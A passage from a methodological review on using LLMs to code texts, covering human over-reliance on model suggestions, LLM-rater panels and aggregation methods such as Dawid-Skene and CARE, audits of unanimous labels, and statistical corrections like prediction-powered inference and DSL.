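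The suggestions did not save time, although part of the increase in time may come from an extra question about how helpful they were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how often they accepted the suggestions.

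The experiment has no independent standard of correctness, so some of the accepted suggestions may have improved the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, asking 2,784 annotators to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the written rules for what counted.

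That last result is the most worrying for coding, because most coding errors are misapplied rules. But every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many would have misread the same rules unaided. Annotators rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right one after each rejection, so the design of the review matters. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, while a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect.

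When people have a model's help, their average accuracy can stay level or rise while they become less able to catch the model's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 61.7% of all questions, almost the same as the 62.5% for people working alone. But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, they were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. People who had a different kind of help, from Gemini, did slightly better overall, at 64.5%, but were right on only 21.8% of the questions Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for people working alone. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause, but the results are consistent with the controlled experiments.

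Reviewing a model's suggested codes is sometimes much faster than coding from scratch. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigning topics to transcripts worked 133.5% faster with suggestions, and those who agreed most with the model sped up most. The study included only a few experts and two documents, and the experts may have been faster partly because they checked less carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so the time saved probably varies too.

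### What agreement means after correction in place

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), an urban planning study, shows how this kind of review enters published reliability figures. In the study, 200 people received information about a street redesign, either as text and pictures or as narrated 360-degree video. They then discussed the plan with two chatbots and could send proposals to the city.

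To code what participants wrote, the researchers developed a codebook by hand, with suggestions from a model, and refined it until a model applied it as they would. Two Claude models then coded the texts, and a third model settled their disagreements. Finally, human reviewers confirmed or corrected each label in place.

For the proposals to the city, kappa between the human reviewer and the models' labels ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.92. Because the reviewer started from the model's answer, these values mostly measure how rarely the reviewer changed it, whereas between blind raters they would indicate excellent reliability. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, calling the figure "verification rather than independent double-coding".

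Suppose a person and a model code the same 100 texts without seeing each other's labels, and each applies a particular code to 50 of them. If they disagree on 20 texts, kappa is 0.60. If the same person instead reviews the model's labels and changes only 4, kappa between the original and corrected labels is 0.92. The corrected data can't show whether the model was accurate enough to need only 4 changes or the reviewer accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen independently.

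A second reviewer does not solve the problem, because two people who start from the same model labels and leave most of them unchanged will also agree closely with each other. For the recall answers and chats, the study averages the agreement between its two reviewers with each reviewer's agreement with the model, and all of these figures depend on the same starting labels.

This matters for results that are close to a threshold. Positive proposals came from 68% of the video group and 53% of the other group, with a p-value of 0.04. Recoding a single participant in the video group as not positive would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The models coded the chats and other texts with the two groups shuffled together. Shuffling is a sensible precaution against treating the groups differently, but it does not show whether the labels are right. Someone who had not seen the models' labels would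 have to code a random sample of the texts to find out how reproducible the coding was.

### Annotators who use an LLM themselves

Researchers may also believe they have blind human labels when they do not. The first estimates of how often crowd workers use LLMs are now old. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the summaries of medical abstracts written by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, involved an LLM. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about a third in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Both figures are for summarising, where chatbots have an obvious advantage, so they don't show how many workers would use one to choose a label.

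More recent estimates of LLM use among crowd workers vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used LLMs for open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a five-minute survey about drones, run in July and August 2025, that recorded copying, pasting and keystrokes. Xu and Malkin suspected LLM use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

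Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and each group had only about 50 people. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they found no suspected use, but the drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The suspected LLM answers were more alike in meaning than the others, as one would expect if the same few models had written them.

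These studies looked for pasted text, which isn't available as evidence when workers pick labels from a list. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for such tasks. The researcher has LLMs label the same items, then measures how far workers' answers agree beyond what the LLM labels predict. If two workers copy the same model, its labels account for their agreement. Two people who read the texts will still tend to agree on some items where both differ from the model. The check therefore needs items on which attentive people and the model differ. If they almost always give the same answer on a code, the check can barely distinguish an honest worker from one who copied.

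## Choosing and combining LLM raters

Most projects can afford human labels for only part of their material, so models label the rest. The team has to decide which models to use, how to combine their answers and which items people should read. Correlated errors affect all three decisions.

### What a panel still adds

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. At the time, most researchers who used a model to grade other models' answers chose GPT-4. Verga and colleagues instead used three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judged separately whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table gives kappa with human judgements on three sets of questions.

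| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. But GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task, partly because of the prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel did slightly better than its best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third.

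Kohli made that second comparison with nine models and got a result less favourable to the panel. The panel roughly matched its best member on MNLI (72.0% against 71.8%) but was 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points behind on the other three tests. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a panel can beat one large model that suits the task badly and still be no better than its own best member.

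A panel usually beats its average member, because voting removes mistakes that only a few models make. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and their vote scored 4.5 points higher. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 32 newer models.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Majority of all 32 | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
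| Best single model | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Majority of the best five | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

The last two rows slightly overstate performance because the researchers picked the best models using the same reference labels they used to score them. Still, five good models did better than the full set of 32.

A team needs human labels for its own task to know which models do well on it. Grok 4.6, for example, was the worst of the 32 models on MNLI and the best on AlphaNLI. Even with human labels, a small sample may not show which model is better. If two models are each right about 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the difference between their scores on 100 items has a margin of error of about ten points. When several models are too close to separate, a small panel is a sensible choice.

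### Majority and weighted votes

In a majority vote, each model labels the item separately and the most common label becomes the final label. An odd number of models prevents ties on a yes-or-no code but not in a scheme with three or more codes, where nine votes can split 4–4–1. A team should choose a rule for ties in advance, such as sending them to a person. In multi-label coding, the models vote on each code separately.

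A weighted vote gives more influence to accurate raters. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, note that such a vote is the best possible rule if the raters' errors are independent and the weights are right. For a yes-or-no code that applies to half the items, the weight of a rater who is right with probability a, and equally often on both kinds of item, is

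w = ln(a / (1 − a))

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. Their log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first rater outvotes the other two combined, and the weighted panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 87% of the time, so weaker raters can make an unweighted panel worse than its best member even when errors are independent.

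The accuracies have to be estimated on human-coded items. Kohli used four fifths of the items to estimate them and scored the vote on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every item had been scored. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy made little difference. The nine accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so the five weakest models together still outweighed the four strongest. Weights this similar could change the result only on the 11 tied items, and overall accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

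### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy and the correct labels together, without any reference labels. Camuffo and colleagues set out the calculation for LLM raters:

1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct. Estimate how common each code is and how often each rater gives each answer when a particular code is correct.
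3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of every possible correct label for each item.
4. Repeat the estimates in step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, so that an item with a 70% chance of being a real case counts as 0.7 of a case. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The probability in step 3 is

P(k) ∝ π_k × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … × θₘₖ

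where π_k is the share of items with code k, and each θ is the probability that a rater would give the answer it gave if k were correct.

Suppose a code applies to 20% of reports. Rater A is cautious, finding 60% of real cases and wrongly flagging only 1% of other reports. Raters B and C each find 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 20% of other reports. On one report, A says yes while B and C say no:

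yes: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0048

no: 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0051

The report has a 48% chance of being a real case. A majority vote would code it as no, two to one, but the method accounts for how rarely A codes yes by mistake.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters err independently among items with the same correct label. If B and C are the same model under two names, the second no adds no information. Leaving it out gives 0.024 for yes and 0.0064 for no, so the chance of a real case is 79% and the final label changes to yes. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a more extreme example with three raters, in which a calculation that assumes independence assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each rater's true accuracy.

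In practice, the raters' accuracies are also estimated, and shared mistakes inflate the estimates for the raters who make them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that errors are independent and finds that the labels can then narrow the error rates only to a range.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid-Skene to only two models, and their labels alone are not enough to determine how accurate each model is. The calculation starts from 400 human labels and a built-in assumption that each model is usually right, and the result depends heavily on them.

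Some newer methods also estimate correlations between raters. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an artificial example to show why these can matter. Suppose models answer at random on harmless reports, but on harmful ones they all give the same answer, yes half the time and no half the time. Each model alone does no better than chance, but unanimity identifies the harmful reports, a pattern Dawid-Skene could not use. Their own method, which allows for correlations between pairs of raters, also outperformed the standard ones on three real datasets labelled by six models.

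### How much combining helped in practice

Kohli compared four ways of combining the nine models' labels. One of them, the correlation-weighted vote, gives less influence to models whose errors overlap with other models' errors.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
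| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-weighted vote | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On AlphaNLI, Dawid-Skene closed about 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent errors. Neither it nor the accuracy-weighted vote closed more on any test. The correlation-weighted vote closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable.

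No method should be expected to close the whole gap, because the prediction describes raters whose mistakes differ from those of the real raters. A team choosing a procedure will learn more from the comparison with the best single model, which beat every method on three of the four tests. Finding that model requires reference labels, but so does calculating either set of weights.

### Modelling a shared bias

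Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate shared biases from the quality that the raters are supposed to measure. If several models favour long answers, their scores reflect both quality and length. A method that allows only one hidden cause of agreement will mistake some of the effect of length for quality. CARE allows several hidden causes and works in three steps:

1. From the scores alone, calculate how closely each pair of models is related once the scores of the other models are taken into account.
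2. Split these relationships into direct links between particular models and a few hidden factors that affect many models.
3. Treat the strongest factor as quality, and weight the models by how closely they follow it.

The third step fails if the shared bias is stronger than the effect of quality. In a simulation of this case, the accuracy of this version of the method, CARE-SVD, fell to about chance. A second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the models into three groups that have no direct links to each other and analyses how the groups' scores vary together. It remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct groups and some labelled items. When the strongest factor may be a bias, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated items to identify the quality factor.

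The CARE paper tested its method on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Six datasets required a choice between two labels, and the other six had numerical scores. On those with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a smaller average error than any method it was compared with. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, comes from one of these datasets and a comparison with majority vote. Compared with a simple average of the models' scores, the reduction was 9%.

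| Accuracy | Majority | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Preferred chatbot answer (Chatbot Arena) | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Better answer (PKU) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Safer answer (PKU) | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred reply (SHP) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Better summary | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

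CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD did so on only three. Dawid-Skene was 15 points worse than the majority vote on both PKU datasets, which shows that a method can do much worse than a majority vote when its assumptions don't fit the raters.

CARE's gains are larger than any in Kohli's tests, but Zhao and colleagues used reference labels for 15% of the items to choose its settings and did not compare it with the best single model. Kohli did not test CARE but argues that it must have the same limit as the other methods. For now, a team with enough labels to tune CARE should also check whether its best single model does as well.

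### Replacing strong but redundant models

Choosing different models may help more than combining the same answers differently. Kohli's MNLI test used nine models, and removing any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had average accuracy but often erred on the same items as Claude and GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models on four datasets, including one of toxic comments. They then took the five or seven most accurate models and tried replacing one or two. In all eight cases, some replacement raised both the accuracy of the majority vote and their measure of how varied the models' errors were.

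On SNLI, the five most accurate models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.7-plus, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.1, and their majority vote was correct on 86.9% of items. Replacing Claude Opus 5 (ranked second) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth) with GPT-5.4 (21st) and DeepSeek V3.2 (last) raised this to 88.4%. A weaker model that makes different mistakes from the others is more likely to change a wrong majority than a strong model that repeats their mistakes.

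Li and colleagues searched for the panels with the most varied errors among those that also gained accuracy. Variety rose by 25–56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1–1.1 points, and on 1,000 items 0.1 points is a single item. The search compared thousands of panels on the same items it used to score them, so luck could account for gains this small. In a repeat on the full NLI datasets, with six of the models replaced, accuracy rose by 0.03–0.26 points. The increase in variety is much clearer, and it is useful because when models make different mistakes, more of those mistakes show up as disagreements that a person can review.

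The search needs human reference labels, because a model's errors can't be identified without them. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of raters stabilized once the sample reached 200 to 300 items, which suggests a minimum sample size. The team should then test the chosen panel on other human-coded items.

Picking one model from each company is easier but less reliable. In Li and colleagues' study, errors were hardly more varied in panels of nine with at most one model per company than in random panels of nine. Kohli's panel of the best model from each of seven companies was equivalent to 1.93 independent raters, slightly below the average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. Panels of five of Kohli's models were equivalent to 1.96 independent raters on average, almost as many as the 2.18 for all nine models.

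### Reviewing disputed items

The split in a panel's vote shows which labels are most doubtful, even when the vote is no better than that of the panel's best member. This table divides Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items by how the nine models voted.

| Vote | Items | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 38 | 21% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 51 | 35% |
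| 5–4 | 116 | 62 | 53% |
| Split among three labels | 111 | 51 | 46% |

A person who reviewed all 681 disputed items, two thirds of the material, could find about 251 of the 280 errors (90%). A team with less time would do better to start with the closest votes, because the 227 items in the last two rows contain about 113 errors, compared with about 64 in a random sample of the same size. These counts assume that the reviewer reaches the reference label, which is optimistic for ambiguous items.

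Some teams have another model settle disagreements between LLM raters before humans review them. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), four models checked software configuration files against a list of good practices and disagreed on 988 items. GPT-5 matched the majority on 564 of these, and the researchers accepted those labels without human review. Experts checked a sample of 79 from the other 424 and agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the sample. This saves a lot of reading, but GPT-5 may share the majority's mistakes, so the 564 labels need a human check too.

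### Auditing the items on which all models agree

Reviewing only the items on which models disagree cannot reveal the 29 errors that Kohli's nine models made unanimously. To estimate how common such errors are, people have to code a random sample of the items on which the models agree, without seeing the models' labels.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026) divides its review in roughly this way. Two models marked errors in written reasoning about audio recordings, and people reviewed and corrected the labels where the models disagreed. Two people also independently checked a sample of the labels on which the models agreed, and they agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable, but the figure compares the two people with each other. An audit should instead report how often people reject labels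 on which the models agreed.

If an audit finds no errors at all, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit for the true error rate. When a share p of the agreed labels is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

The audit of unanimous labels in SynthAVE found no mistakes in 100 items, which rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3% among such labels. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 items without an error.

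A very small audit can miss a serious problem. If a team checked 20 of Kohli's 319 unanimous items, it would have about a 14% chance of missing all 29 errors. With 50 items, the chance would be below 1%, and the team would expect to find four or five errors. It could then look for a common cause, such as the models' tendency to answer "contradiction" too often, and search for similar items. It could also use the audit to correct its overall estimates statistically.

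*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a way to choose additional items for review from those the panel agreed on. It gives each panel decision a risk score based on how uncertain the preferred answer is, how poorly the individual models' answers fit the estimated result, and whether small changes to the input alter their answers. In tests on five benchmarks, the score helped find errors even when most of the panel agreed. It needs no human labels, but it probably works less well when every model is confidently and consistently wrong. The team should therefore review items chosen by risk score in addition to the random audit, and exclude them from the audit's error rate.

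For a rare code, the team should audit unanimous yes and unanimous no labels separately. Suppose every model labels the same 950 of 1,000 reports "no", and an audit of 100 of these finds no mistakes. The error rate among the 950 could still be 3%, or about 28 missed cases. If the models found only 20 real cases among the other 50 reports, they could have missed more than half of all the cases.

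## Using a human-coded sample to correct the results

An audit shows how many labels are wrong, but a study's conclusions also depend on which labels are wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether incident reports about chatbots describe psychological harm more often than reports about other AI systems. There are 1,000 reports of each kind, and 20% of each kind actually describe such harm. A model labels both kinds with 95% accuracy, but all its mistakes on the chatbot reports are false alarms, perhaps because it associates chatbots with distress, while all its mistakes on the other reports are missed cases.

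| | Chatbot reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| True share with psychological harm | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly marked yes | 5% | 0% |
| Wrongly marked no | 0% | 5% |
| Share the model marks yes | 25% | 15% |

The false difference of 10 percentage points is more than five standard errors from zero, so it would pass any ordinary significance test. Labelling more reports or adding models that make the same mistakes would make it look more certain.

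### Errors related to the variable under study

Errors do less damage when the error rates are the same in both groups. If the model finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other reports in each group, true shares of 30% and 20% are measured as 31% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7 but keeps the right direction. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* calls this shrinkage attenuation bias and distinguishes it from directional bias, which comes from an imbalance between false positives and false negatives.

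Even a highly accurate model can produce invalid estimates when its errors are related to the variables in the analysis. Camuffo and colleagues make this point about a model with 95% accuracy, drawing on the econometric framework that Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) present in *Large Language Models*. Ludwig and his co-authors conclude that valid estimates require a validation sample as well as the model's labels.

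Julian Ashwin, Aditya Chhabra and Vijayendra Rao found errors of this kind when language models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh (*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias*, 2025). The models' mistakes were related to interviewees' characteristics, so comparisons between groups of refugees could be misleading. Simpler classifiers trained on careful human coding had less error and less bias. The language models in that study are now several generations old.

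Newer models can still lead to different conclusions. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score the same work tasks for exposure to AI, using the same rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. In a county-level analysis, the estimated effect was negative and significant with one model's scores, and positive but not significant with another's.

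### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They had 18 models label texts for 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, using several prompts, which produced over 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

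The team ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. The table shows how often the results differed.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant effect where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| No significant effect where human labels show one | 32% | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Significant effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
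| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 32% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

The first row is the most worrying. The models' labels created a false effect about three times as often as random labels, which rarely create one because their errors are unrelated to the groups. This suggests that the models' errors often were related to the groups.

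Some of these wrong conclusions are minor. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, Baumann and colleagues count a false effect, although the two results are nearly the same. The rate of false effects approached 70% close to the 0.05 threshold. But errors remained common far from the threshold, and they report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones did better, so current models may have lower error rates.

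Good labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either. The study also found no link between human agreement and this risk, but the evidence is weak because the team had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Agreement was therefore almost perfect on many tasks, which left little variation to study.

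A researcher can also choose a model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

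### Correcting an overall share

A random sample of human labels can remove the model's bias from an estimate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For the share of items with a given code, it has three steps:

1. The model labels every item.
2. People label a random sample of the items without seeing the model's labels.
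3. The researcher subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and the human labels in the sample from the model's overall share.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 items as positive. People then label 400 of them at random, with these results:

| | Humans: yes | Humans: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Model: no | 16 | 260 | 276 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

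In the sample, the model marks 31% as positive and the humans mark 24%. Measured against the human labels, 11% of the items are false positives and 4% are false negatives. The corrected estimate is

30% − (31% − 24%) = 23%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, and gives its variance. In simpler notation, the variance is

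p(1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n

where p is the model's overall share, N the number of items the model labels, n the number people label, d the share of items on which they differ, and b the average difference. Here that is

0.21 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.07²) / 400 ≈ 0.00038

so the standard error is about 0.020. With the 400 human labels alone, the estimate would be 24% with a standard error of about 0.021. Human labels alone would need about 475 items to match the corrected estimate, so the model's 10,000 labels are worth roughly 75 extra human ones.

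Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels, so having the model label another 90,000 items would barely improve the estimate.

A refinement makes better use of the same labels. The researcher can start from the human share and adjust it by only a fraction, λ, of the gap between the model's share in the sample and its share overall:

human share in sample − λ × (model share in sample − model share overall)

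Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best value in this example is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 23.4% and a standard error of about 0.017. The model's labels then reduce the standard error about as much as 250 more human labels would. The real gain would be a little smaller, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same 400 items.

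Both versions need a held-out sample, because the correction would be too small if the team had tuned the prompt on the same 400 items.

### Correcting comparisons and regressions

In the chatbot example, correcting the overall share would leave the false gap of 10 points between the groups. The false alarms in one group balance the missed cases in the other, so the average difference between the model's labels and accurate human labels is zero. The correction has to account for how the errors differ between the groups.

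Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by correcting individual items. It replaces each label with

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R / π) × (Y − Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's label, Y the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the item was chosen for human labelling. Items that nobody checked keep the model's label. For checked items, the difference between the two labels counts for all the similar items that nobody checked.

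With 400 of 10,000 items in the sample, π is 0.04, so each difference counts 25 times. A false positive gets the value 1 − 25 = −24, and a false negative gets 0 + 25 = 25. These values make no sense for a single item, but their average over all 10,000 items is

0.30 + 25 × (16 − 44) / 10,000 = 0.23

which is the same estimate as before. The advantage is that the researcher can use the new values as the outcome in a regression, which then corrects each group or variable for its own errors.

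Suppose people label 200 of the chatbot reports and 200 of the others. The corrected difference is zero on average, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 7.8 points using the 400 human labels alone. Without the correction, the margin is only 3.5 points, but the estimated difference averages 10 points when the true difference is zero.

The selection probabilities don't have to be equal. A team can have people check more of the items on which models disagree, as long as it records each item's probability and every item has some chance of selection. If people check only disputed items, π is zero for the rest, and the method can't correct mistakes in those items. Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, chooses items mainly by predicted error but draws a tenth of the selection uniformly at random.

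### How much human labelling a model can save

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the model's labels and the human labels. With a well-chosen λ and unlimited model labels, the human sample is worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size. In the example with 400 human labels, ρ² is about 0.40, so the limit is 1.7 times. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where its simulations put the gain at about 1.5 times.

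In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the use of one model to judge whether another model's answers are correct. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A more accurate judge can save more. When they tested real judges, they found smaller savings than the theoretical limit.

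The reason is simple for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the evaluated model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, with a above one half, and the judge's verdicts are right equally often. The correlation is highest when the judge's only mistakes are rejecting correct answers, which gives ρ² = 1 − 1 / (2a). The formula then gives a gain of 2a, which cannot exceed 2. If both are right 90% of the time, the human sample is worth at most 1.8 times its size.

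The same algebra applies to a yes-or-no code, where *a* is the share of the more common answer. The limit therefore holds whenever a model matches people no more often than always giving the more common answer would. This is often the case for rare codes. Suppose people apply a code to 2% of reports, and a model wrongly applies it to 3% of all reports and misses it in 0.5%. The model agrees with people on 96.5% of reports, but always answering "no" would agree on 98%.

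For this code, the simple correction with λ = 1 makes the standard error about a third larger than with human labels alone, because the model's errors vary more than the code itself does. Even with the best λ, the gain is at most 1.3 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found a similar pattern for a correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The advantage over human labels was largest when the true share was near one half, and it grew with the judge's accuracy.

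Combining models can increase the gain in precision if they make different mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) found in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the choice of model could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. DSL corrected the bias but widened the confidence intervals. Combining several open models, with weights learned from labelled items, recovered much of the lost precision.

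A different kind of model may be the most useful addition to such a combination. When politicians' tweets were coded as civil or uncivil, the five best LLM set-ups were all wrong on 298 tweets. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller type of model that learns the task from human-labelled examples, was right on 182 of these. The five LLM set-ups would outvote RoBERTa on all 182 in a majority vote, but a correction can still use its labels, because it needs only labels that help predict the human ones.

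Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic about corrections. Using 100 human labels alone produced false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% for an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. DSL and confidence-driven inference also greatly reduced false effects, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mix. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

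An uncorrected analysis misses fewer effects than a corrected one partly because it treats thousands of biased labels as certain, which makes its confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. It is fairer to compare the corrected analysis with one that uses only the human labels. In a large sample, a correction with a well-chosen λ should be at least as precise, but in a small one, having to estimate extra quantities can cancel the benefit. A team that can afford 1,000 human labels should therefore calculate both estimates and their standard errors before assuming that the model's labels help.

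### Errors that remain after correction

The corrected estimate shows what the human raters would have found if they had labelled everything. If they make mistakes, the correction reproduces them.

Suppose the people and the model in the example with 10,000 items both miss the same positive items, which make up 3% of the total. The true share is then 26%, but the corrected estimate stays at 23% because the human and model labels agree on those items. With 400 human labels, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 27% and includes the true share, but with 4,000 it narrows to about 21.5% to 24.5% and excludes it. More labels from the same people would therefore make the team more confident in a wrong estimate.

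The correction can also replace right labels with wrong ones. The model marked 44 items as positive that the humans marked as negative. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, an expert sided with the model in nearly half of the comparisons. If an expert sided with the model on half of these 44 items, the right estimate would be 28.5%, which is closer to the model's uncorrected 30% than to the corrected 23%. *AI and Research Methods* warns that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks.

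Once the standard error is small enough, the quality of the human sample matters more than its size. A team with a fixed budget may get better results by having experts label 400 items and settle their disagreements than by having crowd workers label 2,000.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Prediction-powered inference and DSL both assume that every item has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose a method for texts where the codebook allows more than one. Instead of choosing a label for such a text, the researcher calculates the result twice, once with all ambiguous texts as "no" and once with all of them as "yes". The true share lies between

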